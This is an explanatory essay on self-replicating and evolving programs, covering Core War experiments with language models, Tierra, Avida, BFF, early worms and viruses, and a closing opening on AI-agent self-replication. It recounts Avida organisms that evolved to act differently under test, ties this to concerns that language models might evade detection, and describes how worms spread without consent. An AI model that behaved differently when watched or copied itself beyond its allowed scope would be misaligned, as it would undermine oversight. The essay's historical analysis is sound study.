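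In the second experiment, each new program faced all its predecessors. The system evolved one program to beat the starting program, then another to beat both of those, and so on. Kumar and colleagues repeated this from 96 starting programs, then tested the winners of each round against 317 human-written programs that had played no part in the evolution. On average, later winners defeated or tied with more of them. One evolved program defeated 80.1 per cent of the human-written programs and tied with another 4.4 per cent.

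Making new programs face all their predecessors also made the system less likely to go round in circles. If a new program only has to beat the last winner, the system can cycle through the same strategies, as if replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock. Kumar and colleagues counted trios of winners that beat each other in this way, and found 77 per cent fewer when new programs faced up to ten predecessors instead of one.

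The winners from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, although their source code stayed as varied as before. Sakana AI, which did the work with MIT, compares this in its summary, *Digital Red Queen*, to birds and bats evolving wings separately. The comparison somewhat overstates the result, because the trend is weak, does not appear in every run, and shows up only in statistics over many runs. The team estimates that the winners would need an exponential number of rounds to become fully alike in this way.

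*DEI* (2026) has since extended the method to several different language models, which pass their winning programs to each other.

### Reading the opponent's code

Darwin's players improved by studying each other's programs. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same opportunity in Core War. The models edited their programs between rounds and could read the program their opponent had used in the previous round.

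Access to the opponent's code helped less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the code in 99.3 per cent of rounds and won 53.2 per cent of them, slightly fewer than when it couldn't look. GPT-5 looked in only 12.8 per cent of rounds and won 74.6 per cent, somewhat more than without access. Such infrequent reading seems unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Yang and colleagues also had models from 2025 work their way up a ladder of 264 human-written programs, and none reached the top. Most runs ended because a model failed to win the deciding last round, not because it lost most of the rounds. The models often changed their programs without testing whether the changes helped, and misread the records of earlier battles. In Digital Red Queen, the simulator tested every change, so the language model could be wrong most of the time without doing damage.

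### Skill that fits one memory

When the goal is survival, a program can hardly pass the test without achieving the goal, because the test measures survival almost directly. A Core War program that stays alive has met the goal, however strange its method. GenProg, in contrast, passed a sorting test with an empty list, which was useless to anyone who wanted a sorted one.

But the people who run such games also want a good contest, and survival doesn't guarantee one. McIlroy's 15-instruction program would have been unkillable under the original rules. Kumar and colleagues had to alter their simulator because some of the language model's programs exploited unusual cases in it, for example by making numbers grow extremely large. In both cases people changed the rules after seeing what the programs did, as the Traveller organisers had done with EURISKO's fleets.

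The resulting skill is also very narrow. Dwarf is safe from its own bombs in a core of 8,000 cells, but in a core of 8,001 it would destroy its own jump instruction on its first pass through memory. Morris's program was unbeatable only under Darwin's rules, and the three players thought a little randomness in the umpire would have made the game interesting again. Neither game rewards a program for sorting a list or adding two numbers unless that helps it fight.

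Sakana AI considers this isolation an advantage, because a program written in an artificial language for an artificial machine can't do harm outside it. Kumar and colleagues hope to use the method elsewhere, such as to find weaknesses in real software before attackers do. That would require a new evaluator, and someone would have to decide what counts as winning.

A program can also survive without leaving descendants. One of Dewdney's readers, Frederick Stahl of Missouri, had earlier built a small world on an IBM 650 in which programs crawled through memory, "ate" any nonzero words, and copied themselves when they had eaten enough. The copies sometimes contained random changes. Stahl gave up after a single full run, in which a mutant that could not reproduce ate the only program that could. He concluded that interesting results would take extraordinarily large memories and long runs. Tierra,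 which Art Electronic Media's *Darwin (programming game)* describes as a derivative of Core War, was later based on copying with random changes.

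## Tierra and Avida: self-copying programs without a task and with one

Core War's replicators copy themselves exactly, so they improve only when someone rewrites them. If copying sometimes introduces errors and memory is limited, programs can change without a programmer, and versions that copy themselves faster replace slower ones. The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra this way and gave its programs no task. Avida, a similar system built later, also rewards programs for solving small logic problems.

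### Barricelli's number organisms

Barricelli ran the oldest experiment of this kind in 1953, using self-copying integers on von Neumann's computer at Princeton. In his earliest version, worked out by hand on graph paper, each number stayed in its square and copied itself as many squares away as its value, in one direction if positive and the other if negative. When two numbers copied themselves into the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation.

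This world had copying, inherited changes and competition for space, but it soon settled into a stable state. Barricelli complained that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He therefore changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number at a particular place nearby. The second number also determined where the copy went. Numbers could then spread only in groups. *From Idea to Reality* reports that these groups repaired damage, exchanged parts and acquired parasites. Barricelli made successful species from his runs compete and concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

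Barricelli's later experiments, in which groups of numbers played the game Tac Tix, had mixed results. He chose the game and read sixteen consecutive numbers in each group as that group's strategy. Neither the game nor this way of reading a strategy could evolve. In his last paper on the subject, in 1987, he suggested dropping the game and letting the groups evolve parts, such as membranes, that would help them survive under the ordinary rules of their world.

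### A world for imperfect copies

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, pointed out that biology has only one case to study, life on Earth, and he wanted to create a second in a computer. He counted a system as living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, meaning it could produce structures that its designer had neither built in nor foreseen.

The main obstacle was that almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. Ray therefore designed a simulated computer with only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. By his count, Core War's language has about $10^{11}$ instructions if each combination of an instruction and its numbers counts separately. A jump in Tierra specifies a short pattern instead of an address, and the machine searches nearby memory for the complementary pattern, so 0 0 0 1 leads to the nearest 1 1 1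 0. Programs can read and execute each other's code but can't overwrite it.

Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions and works like this:

1. It searches for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts the two addresses to get its length.
2. It requests a block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
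4. It releases the copy, which gets its own simulated processor, and goes back to step 2.

Tierra's ancestor program only copies itself, and Ray originally wrote it just to debug the simulator. Starting from a single ancestor, about 375 programs fill 80 per cent of the 60,000-instruction memory after the system has executed about 400,000 instructions.

From then on, a routine called the reaper makes room by removing the program at the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, and a program that causes errors moves forward, so the oldest and most faulty tend to go first. The simulator flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. It also occasionally changes other parts of memory at random and sometimes executes an instruction slightly incorrectly.

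### Why shorter programs win

The programs take turns on the processor. The ancestor is 80 instructions long and executes 813 instructions to copy itself, or about ten for each instruction copied. Suppose every program of length $L$ executes $10L$ instructions per copy and gets $s$ instructions per turn. A copy then takes $10L/s$ turns, so a program of 40 instructions makes two copies in the time the ancestor makes one.

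Because the copies also copy themselves, the shorter program's population quadruples in the time the ancestor's doubles, ignoring deaths. If the reaper removes both kinds at the same rate, the ratio of short programs to long ones doubles with every generation of the ancestor. Short programs that are initially outnumbered a thousand to one become as numerous as the long ones after about ten generations.

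This advantage depends on a setting that Ray controlled. He could make the length of a turn proportional to $L^p$, and a copy then takes

$$\frac{10L}{sL^p} = \frac{10}{s}\,L^{1-p}$$

turns. With $p = 0$, every program gets the same time and short ones win. With $p = 1$, length makes no difference, and with a larger $p$, long programs have the advantage. Nobody wrote a fitness formula for Tierra, but whoever chose $p$ had a large say in which programs would do well.

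The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to Messenger, a University of Delaware publication. The ancestor was only 3.6 times as long, so the smaller program must also have needed fewer steps for each instruction it copied. In another run, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, so it checked less often whether it had finished. Programmers use the same technique, but nobody had written it into Tierra.

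### Parasites and resistant hosts

Many of the short programs could not copy themselves without help. Changing a single bit in the ancestor can turn the pattern that marks its copying routine into the one that marks the end of the program. The altered program then calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only the first 45, which leaves out the copying routine.

The 45-instruction offspring still contains the instruction to call a copying routine. The simulator searches for the matching pattern, finds it in a neighbour, and executes the neighbour's code for the parasite. The neighbour loses nothing directly, but it has a faster competitor. If parasites become too common, many are too far from a host, so their calls fail and the errors move them towards the front of the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in turn.

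Some hosts with 79 instructions evolved resistance. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas with the ancestor it survived indefinitely. A parasite with 51 instructions later overcame this resistance. Other hosts captured a parasite's processor when it used their copying routine, and from then on the processor copied the host.

Parasites also kept the population more varied. Ray ran hosts of 20 different lengths without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

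### Open-ended evolution and why it stopped

Ray thought that researchers limit what can evolve when they decide in advance which programs should reproduce. He believed organisms need to be free to "invent their own fitness functions" by finding ways to exploit each other. The parasites are evidence for this view, because nothing in the ancestor or the simulator describes parasitism. Ultimately, he hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that he dated to about 600 million years ago.

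Nothing on that scale followed. *More Recent Developments*, a survey of self-reproducing systems, finds that every artificial evolutionary system so far has reached a more or less stable state after an initial burst of activity. The survey does not explain why, but Ray's results suggest some reasons why Tierra stabilized.

When selection favours small size, a program can lose only so many instructions before it can no longer copy itself, even with a neighbour's help. In runs where length made no difference, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions within a million or two steps. They didn't settle at substantially larger sizes, even in runs of up to 2.86 billion steps.

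Copying errors may limit how long programs can grow. At the usual error rates, a program of 80 instructions makes between 92 and 97 per cent of its copies without a flipped bit, compared with between 25 and 57 per cent for a program of 1,400 instructions. Two communities died out soon after their programs had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and Ray suspected that these programs had become too long to copy themselves accurately.

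The most important reason is probably that Tierra gives programs little to do. A program can gain only processor time and memory, and it can use them only to make copies. When selection favoured large programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions, but a longer program does not necessarily do anything more interesting.

### Avida's price list

Avida gives programs another way to get processor time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to study how evolution produces something too complicated to appear in one step. The ancestor program had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. A program's basic share of processor time was proportional to its length, as with $p = 1$ in Tierra, so shorter programs had no automatic advantage.

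A program could earn more time by reading in two strings of 32 binary digits and writing out the correct result of a logic operation. There were nine such operations. Each multiplied the program's processor time by a fixed factor, once in its life:

| Operation | Factor |
|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 2 each |
| AND, OR_N | 4 each |
| OR, AND_N | 8 each |
| NOR, XOR | 16 each |
| EQU | 32 |

The factors multiply, so a program that performs all nine gets about 34 million ($2^{25}$) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none.

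EQU is the hardest. It writes a 1 wherever the two inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, nand, which gives 0 if both digits are 1 and otherwise 1, and EQU needs at least five of them. With the shortened inputs X = 1100 and Y = 1010, one way to do it is:

| Step | Result | Operation performed so far | Factor if the program outputs it |
|---|---|---|---|
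| *a* = X nand Y | 0111 | NAND | 2 |
| *b* = X nand *a* | 1011 | OR_N | 4 |
| *c* = Y nand *a* | 1101 | OR_N, with X and Y exchanged | no further reward |
| *d* = *b* nand *c* | 0110 | XOR | 16 |
| *d* nand *d* | 1001 | EQU | 32 |

A program can therefore be rewarded for partial progress. The ancestor could not perform even the easiest operation, and no single mutation would have enabled it to do so.

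### Paying for the steps

Lenski and colleagues offered all nine rewards to 50 populations of 3,600 programs each, and 23 of the populations evolved EQU. They rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, and none evolved it. These populations tried more distinct programs on average, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, so a lack of attempts can't explain the difference.

This is the most direct evidence so far for Minsky's and Newell's objection to scoring only the final result. The smaller rewards only changed which unfinished programs had descendants, without making the language more powerful or the mutations better.

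Avida also needed less planning than the graded sequence of problems that Minsky wanted. Lenski and colleagues tried leaving out each of the eight simpler rewards, and every pair of them, with ten populations for each of the 36 cases. EQU evolved at least once in every case and in 124 of the 360 populations (34 per cent), compared with 46 per cent when they rewarded everything. The difference could be due to chance. No particular step was necessary, but the experiments do not show how many rewards one could remove before EQU stopped evolving.

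The routes were also very indirect. In one population traced in full, EQU appeared after 111 changes in the line of descent. The second-to-last change destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change in the first program with EQU, EQU disappeared, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded a change that EQU depended on.

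Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a goal with useful intermediate steps, and replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good answer for biology, but the objection remains for someone who wants a particular program. The researchers knew that all nine operations could be built from nand and could rank them by difficulty, whereas few people who need a new program know its useful intermediate steps that well.

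### Organisms that stopped copying under test

Rewards like these also produced one of the clearest cases of programs evolving to pass a test. Charles Ofria, one of the researchers on the EQU study, wanted to know how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates. They can become less vulnerable to mutations, but they can also reproduce faster by performing rewarded tasks. To study only how they become less vulnerable, he tried to prevent them from evolving to reproduce faster.

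After each mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, which should have kept copying rates from ever rising. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that the rates stayed level at first and later began to climb.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers and copied at full speed otherwise. They appeared unable to reproduce during the test, so the system kept them. The test had selected for this behaviour by deleting every faster mutant that copied normally there.

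He then gave the test environment inputs from the same random distribution as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because some programs now performed their tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. The system tested only new mutants, so once a program passed, its exact copies were not tested.

The final solution removed the separate test, which programs could detect. It tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleted any program that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

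Unlike EURISKO's rule H59, Ofria's organisms could not change the records that determined whether they survived. The test measured their behavior accurately, but it failed because they behaved differently afterwards. METR similarly worries that a later language model might learn to avoid detection.

### Replicators from random code

People wrote the first self-copying program in both Tierra and Avida. Some researchers have tried to start without a handwritten one. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Koza found self-copying LISP programs by random search and then evolved them further. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started from random bytes and let the programs rewrite each other.

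Their main system, BFF, contains 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, written in a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, so a random program contains two or three instructions on average. In each round, the system joins random pairs of programs end to end, runs each pair as a single program and then separates the halves. Either half can overwrite bytes in the other. The system doesn't score programs, and only a mutation or another program's writing can remove one.

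In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, a self-copying program took over within 16,000 rounds. The researchers could tell because a memory full of copies compresses much smaller than random bytes. One replicator wrote its copy backwards, but its code was a palindrome, so the copy was still correct.

To check whether the replicators had been present by chance at the start, the team ran 1,000 populations, which they call soups, for only 128 rounds. A replicator took over in 3 of them. When the team planted a working replicator at the start, it took over within that time in 22 per cent of runs. If replicators that arise by chance take over about as often, only 1 or 2 per cent of the soups started with one. Takeovers were about as common without mutation, so mutation was not essential. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most replicators arose because programs modified themselves and each other.

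Replicators do not arise spontaneously in every language. The team also tried SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction. The shortest replicator they wrote by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Planted replicators often took over quickly, but none arose from random code in billions of executions. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up at random about once in $10^{60}$ attempts. Many different strings might work, but the comparison suggests that replicators arise easily only where very short ones are possible.

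### Finding a replicator and spreading it

In July 2026 some of the same researchers revised part of this account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had developed a test that recognises a single replicator, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over. They could then compare BFF with a process that simply generates new random programs, without any interaction:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
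|---|---|
| BFF, with programs rewriting each other | 5 million |
| Random, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with the byte frequencies BFF produces shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Programs are 64 bytes long, so the byte 64 makes it easier for a program to start reading at its own first byte and writing at its neighbour's first byte.

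BFF finds replicators faster than completely random sampling, but random sampling that uses BFF's byte frequencies is faster still. Much of the benefit of interaction may therefore come from filling the soup with more instructions. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search.

But the advantage of random changes depends on someone choosing the right bytes. When the team mutated existing programs at a rate of one byte in 200, the search needed 1.9 million programs with the best distribution of bytes, still fewer than BFF, and 950 million with all bytes equally likely. Most of that improvement came from a person who knew what a replicator requires, much as Campaigne's approved list of instructions made his searches easier.

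Interaction is still necessary for a replicator to spread, since programs that never write to each other cannot fill a soup with copies. The team also blocked interactions that combined previously copied pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, usually only somewhat more slowly, but they no longer took over. The 2024 study had detected replicators by their takeovers, so it could not separate their appearance from their spread.

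*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) draws a close parallel between BFF's replicators and Barricelli's groups, because both arise from local rules without a designer. But Barricelli's single numbers could already copy themselves, at least with help, while most of BFF's initial programs could not.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ask whether anyone could guide such a soup towards increasingly complex functions. In Avida, none of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, which suggests that rewarding only the desired function would not be enough.

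## Worms and viruses written to be useful

The self-copying programs in Tierra, Avida and BFF ran inside simulated computers and could not leave them. From about 1971, programmers also wrote programs that moved or copied themselves between real computers, and some carried a useful payload, like the extra machine F in von Neumann's design.

A person writes the payload, so its purpose can be as clear as that of any other program. But the copies often run on other people's computers, and they can multiply faster than the author expects. Many of the proposed jobs also turned out not to need a program that copies itself.

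### Creeper and Reaper

The earliest examples ran on the ARPANET, the network that preceded the Internet. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe a demonstration program called Creeper, which Bob Thomas wrote at the engineering company Bolt Beranek and Newman. Creeper began to print a file on one computer, stopped, found another computer with the same operating system, moved itself and its files there, and continued.

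This first Creeper ran on one machine at a time and moved between machines without copying itself. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that sometimes copied itself. A companion program, Reaper, moved through the network, looked for copies of Creeper and logged them out.

Reaper had a definite job, but the job existed only because of Creeper.

### The Xerox worm

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. Many stood idle at night. They wanted to use the idle machines as one large computer, so they wrote programs that spread to whichever machines were free. They called these programs worms, after the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

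A worm consisted of segments, each on a different machine. It grew like this:

1. A segment asked other machines, one after another, whether they were idle.
2. An idle machine, which would normally be running a memory test, answered that it was.
3. The segment asked that machine to restart and load a new program over the network.
4. The machine loaded a copy of the worm from the segment and became a segment itself.

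Nothing on the network could force an Alto to restart, so a worm could not take over a machine that somebody was using. A user could also reclaim a machine at any time by restarting it. Some people left disks in idle machines, so Shoch and Hupp omitted the code for writing to a disk. They considered writing on someone's disk "a profoundly antisocial act".

Each segment regularly sent its status to all the others. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as dead and assigned one machine to find a replacement. With $n$ segments, each round of reports takes $n(n-1)$ messages, which is 12 for four segments but 9,900 for 100. Many worms had only three or four segments, enough to survive the loss of a machine.

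### From staying alive to doing a job

The first worm Shoch and Hupp built was the "existential" worm, whose only purpose was to stay alive. Programs in Core War have the same goal, but this worm had no opponent. Machines failed too rarely to test the recovery procedure properly, so each segment had a timer that stopped it after a random interval. The remaining segments then had to replace it.

Later versions had payloads. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens throughout the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people at a time they had chosen. Every segment kept the full list of calls, so none would be lost if one machine failed. In a third version, used for animation, a control machine sent out the positions of objects and the segments drew the frames in parallel.

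The most practical worm tested the network. Some pairs of Altos had more trouble communicating than others, and the only way to find them was to have every machine exchange messages with every other. For 100 machines, that makes 4,950 pairs. A control program started a worm of three segments, which then loaded the test program onto as many as 120 machines, so nobody had to walk to each one and load it by hand.

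A central computer could also have sent the test program to every machine, without any self-copying, but this might have been slow. When a test ended, the machines had to wait for random periods before reloading their normal program, because 120 simultaneous requests would have overloaded the server that supplied it. A worm avoids some of this congestion because each segment can supply the program to the next.

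Copying was easier to justify for the alarm clock, which had to keep working when machines failed. But a few permanent copies on chosen machines would probably have been reliable enough to wake people up.

### The night the machines crashed

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight. The next morning they found dozens of crashed machines. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm detected an idle machine, loaded its program, and crashed the machine again.

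They suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines and could no longer start properly. Some healthy segments were still running somewhere in the building and kept searching for replacements, but every machine they took over crashed. Some of the machines were behind locked doors.

Shoch and Hupp had prepared for something like this. A separate control program could send a message over the network that would stop every segment, whatever else it was doing. They sent it and the worm stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

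The code that responded to this message was part of the worm, so each copy included it. If the corruption had affected that code, some segments might have ignored the message.

A worm could also grow too large without any corruption. Suppose it has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone temporarily disconnects the equipment in the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other, cannot distinguish a broken connection from a failed segment, and starts a replacement on another machine. When the connection returns, four machines are running a worm that should have two, even though every segment followed its rule correctly.

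Shoch and Hupp added more checks. For example, a segment shut itself down if it kept having trouble receiving reports, because they treated this as a sign that the segment was the cause. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could restrict or stop a worm that grew beyond set limits.

Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, wrote in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994) that worms left running overnight often got out of control, which forced Shoch and Hupp to stop. Shoch and Hupp themselves describe only one such night, and report that after the initial test period the worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, with one running for over a month. Their account seems more reliable because it is first-hand.

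### Cohen's definition of a virus

A worm is a complete program that runs by itself. Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, studied programs that attach themselves to other programs, and Len Adleman suggested the name "virus" for them. Cohen thought of his first experiment on 3 November 1983, for a weekly seminar on computer security.

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. When someone runs an infected program, the virus runs with that person's permissions and can infect programs that person is allowed to change. If a second person runs one of those programs, the virus can spread further, even to people who have never shared anything with the first.

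Cohen tested this five times on a shared Unix computer, with permission. He carried out every infection by hand and caused no damage. In each test he gained full control of the system in less than an hour, and once in less than five minutes. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments.

The definition doesn't mention harm or any other purpose. Cohen points out that a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by this definition, and he calls it a legitimate virus. Bontchev considers the definition too broad for practical use. He notes that it even covers DISKCOPY, a program for duplicating disks, when the disk being copied contains DISKCOPY.

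### Why no detector can be right about every program

Anyone who wants to allow useful viruses and block harmful ones must first be able to recognise a virus. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. It reads the code of any program and always answers correctly whether that program is a virus. Now imagine another program, C, which contains D and works as follows:

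1. C gives its own code to D and waits for the answer.
2. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing.
3. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program.

If D classifies C as a virus, C never infects anything, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies C as not a virus, C infects a program, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

The common summary of this result, that no program can detect every virus, is slightly inaccurate, because a detector that called every program a virus would catch them all. It would be useless, though, because it would also reject every harmless program. Cohen said in an interview with USC Viterbi, the engineering school of his old university, that a scanner will produce false alarms, miss viruses or run forever.

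Despite the proof, a scanner can detect a particular virus. One of Cohen's examples starts with the number 1234567 so that it can recognise programs it has already infected, and a scanner can look for the same number. But the virus writer can then change the number, and someone has to update the scanner.

Watching what a program does instead of reading its code doesn't solve the problem, because a program may infect others only under certain conditions. Ofria's organisms in Avida passed their test in a similar way.

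Bontchev sees no reason to think that telling good viruses from bad ones would be much easier than telling viruses from other programs. Telling good from bad also requires a judgement about purpose, because the code that deletes an old file is the same whether or not the owner wanted to keep it.

### A virus that saves disk space

Cohen thought that viruses could be useful, and in his paper he described one that compresses programs. It looks for an uninfected program, requests the user's permission, compresses the program and attaches itself to the front. When someone runs the infected program, the virus looks for another program to compress, then unpacks the original and runs it. Cohen estimated that this could save more than half the space that programs occupy on an average system, though compressed programs would take longer to start.

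This benefit comes from compression, which doesn't require a program that copies itself. An ordinary program can go through the disk once, compress every file and attach only a short unpacking routine to each. The virus also has to attach its code for compressing and infecting other programs. If that code occupies 4,000 bytes and compression halves a program's size, a 6,000-byte program shrinks to 3,000 bytes but ends up at 7,000 with the virus attached. Only programs longer than 8,000 bytes get smaller.

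Somebody later wrote a family of such viruses for personal computers, called Cruncher. Users could set it to install itself without asking permission, but according to Bontchev they could not permanently refuse it.

### The Morris worm

In 1987, Cohen applied to the National Science Foundation for money to study countermeasures. The foundation turned him down because the subject "wasn't of current interest", he told Lemos (2003) in *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure*. In November 1988, a worm written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, spread across the Internet. *More Recent Developments* lists it among the first Internet worms to cause widespread damage and attract mainstream press attention. Morris's father, also called Robert, had written the program that ended the game of Darwin at Bell Laboratories.

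The worm harmed computers by running so many copies of itself on each one that little capacity was left for anything else. It did not delete files or do any deliberate damage. The usual estimate is that it infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the Internet at the time.

Morris had tried to prevent this. A new copy checked whether another was already running on the same computer, and if so, one of the two was supposed to stop. But one in seven copies skipped this check and kept running, apparently so that administrators could not keep the worm out by installing a fake copy.

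This rule gave each arriving copy a one-in-seven chance of staying for good, but it did not limit how many copies could build up on a computer. If 700 copies arrived at one machine, about 100 would stay. More copies also arrived as more computers became infected, because each infected computer sent out copies. The rule therefore slowed the build-up but could not stop it.

The Xerox worm had a target size, and its segments exchanged updates on how many there were. It also had a stop message that worked. Morris had no equivalent way to stop the copies of his worm once he saw what was happening.

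### Welchia

Unlike Morris's worm, Welchia, released in August 2003, had a useful job to do. Another worm, Blaster, was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that many people had not yet patched. Welchia got into computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. Its author also programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

Before trying to enter a computer, Welchia sent a short message to check whether a machine was at that address. These messages clogged networks. One copy sending 100 messages a second would hardly disturb a large company's network, but 1,000 copies would send 100,000 a second. Each copy could work as its author intended while together they made the network unusable.

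Welchia had a clear goal and used a genuine Microsoft patch. Its author specified what one copy should do to one computer, but not how much traffic all the copies together could cause.

Cohen had given a reason why someone might use a replicator for this kind of work. If a system keeps running during a clean-up, a virus can reinfect just-cleaned programs, so he thought removal would probably be impossible unless the remover spread faster than the virus. Other options are to shut the system down, or to isolate a few users at a time and clean their files. Both need the cooperation of the people in charge, and Welchia's author acted without it.

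### Cohen's case for benevolent viruses

Cohen went on to argue for what he called benevolent viruses. His argument that depends most on self-copying is that they could use idle computers, since most computers are idle nearly all the time. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes his idea of mobile programs that find this unused capacity and copy themselves into it, so that huge numbers of them can work on a large problem in parallel. The programs would survive even as individual machines came and went. The Xerox worm followed the same plan on a much smaller scale.

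His most developed example was the maintenance virus, which copies itself to the computers on a network and does routine work such as deleting temporary files. It enters a computer only if it finds a file with a particular name, which serves as the administrator's invitation. Each copy records how much work it has done and shuts down if it has done too little. This should keep the number of copies in proportion to the work available.

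That is an internal score like the ones EURISKO used, and it has a similar weakness. A count of deleted files doesn't show whether anyone needed them deleted.

### Bontchev's objections

Bontchev asked the members of Virus-L, an online forum about computer viruses, why they thought a beneficial virus was a bad idea. He sorted their answers into twelve objections. The main ones concern control, consent, compatibility and waste.

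Authors lose control of a virus when they release it. It may reach computers on which nobody has tested it, including models newer than the virus. Every large program has faults, and developers can usually publish a new version, but a virus writer has to find and replace copies in unknown places. Dibbell (1995) reports in *Viruses Are Good for You* that a virus called Den Zuk was still reproducing six years after it left Indonesia.

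Consent matters even if the virus is helpful. In many countries it is illegal to change other people's data without permission, whatever the result. Dibbell interviewed a virus writer known as Hellraiser, who had first given up destructive viruses and then stopped writing viruses altogether because he decided it was wrong to put them on other people's systems even if they did no damage.

A virus can request permission, but that may cause trouble too. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that controls life-support equipment. A program has to run urgently, but the virus delays it with a prompt for permission to infect it. If nobody is there to answer, the patient could die.

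Compatibility problems arise because some programs check their own code and refuse to run if it has changed. Any virus that attaches itself to such a program disables it. Virus scanners also flag useful viruses, and users then lose as much time as they would over a harmful one.

Bontchev applied the objections to four kinds of virus that people had proposed or built. One removes other viruses. The second is the file compressor, and the third, by the writer Mark Ludwig, encrypts disks with a password. The last is Cohen's maintenance virus. The table gives his verdicts on five of the objections:

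| Objection | Virus remover | File compressor | Disk encryptor | Maintenance virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its author cannot control it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly solved |
| It changes data without consent | Yes | No | No | No |
| It conflicts with other software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left to administrators |
| It wastes resources | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A program that doesn't copy itself would do the job as well or better | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

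The last objection is the only one of the twelve that he upholds against all four. Ludwig's virus is a particularly clear case, because encrypting a disk took so long that the program was practical only with its automatic spreading switched off. Computers on a network normally delete their own temporary files on a schedule, and the maintenance virus adds work by copying itself between them without making the deletion any faster.

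### What would need self-copying

Bontchev did not reject the idea entirely. He proposed that a useful virus should be a separate program that changes no others and enters a computer only when a user actively requests it. Digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a program and whether anyone has altered it, would protect both sides from impostors.

This answers most of the objections, but it removes most of what distinguishes a virus from other programs. A program that a user requests and receives from a known supplier is close to an ordinary download. Copying from site to site would mainly save the supplier some network traffic.

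His best example has the same difficulty. A company wants the latest virus scanner on each of its thousands of computers. Whenever a computer tries to connect to the network, a program checks its scanner's version and offers an update, and anyone who refuses the update can't connect. Bontchev counts this as a beneficial virus under Cohen's definition, because the scanner package copies parts of itself to other machines. But he adds that the copying part can stay on the server, in which case the scanner spreads only from there and not from the updated computers. He concedes that most people would not call this a virus, and says much of the dispute comes from the two sides using different definitions.

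Using idle computers doesn't require replication either. A central server can send pieces of a problem to volunteers who have installed a program to work on them. A self-replicating program has an advantage when there is no reliable central server, or when it has to replace lost copies of itself without help. The Xerox alarm clock was a small example.

A self-copying program can also quickly reach computers whose owners have done nothing to fix them, as Welchia did, but those owners haven't consented. If they all agreed to receive the patch, Microsoft could send it to them directly.

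Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus. *Are There Good Viruses?*, an undated article, reports that he had not yet paid anyone. WeLiveSecurity's *Worms and Leeches* (2008) says that people reinvent the idea of a useful virus every so often, and that anti-malware researchers generally react with distaste.

### Measuring self-replication in AI agents

Programmers wrote the copying routines for all these worms and viruses. An agent built on a language model might be able to work out how to copy itself without being given such a routine. It would have to move far more than a few thousand bytes, since a large language model's files are enormous, and it would have to obtain the expensive hardware needed to run them.

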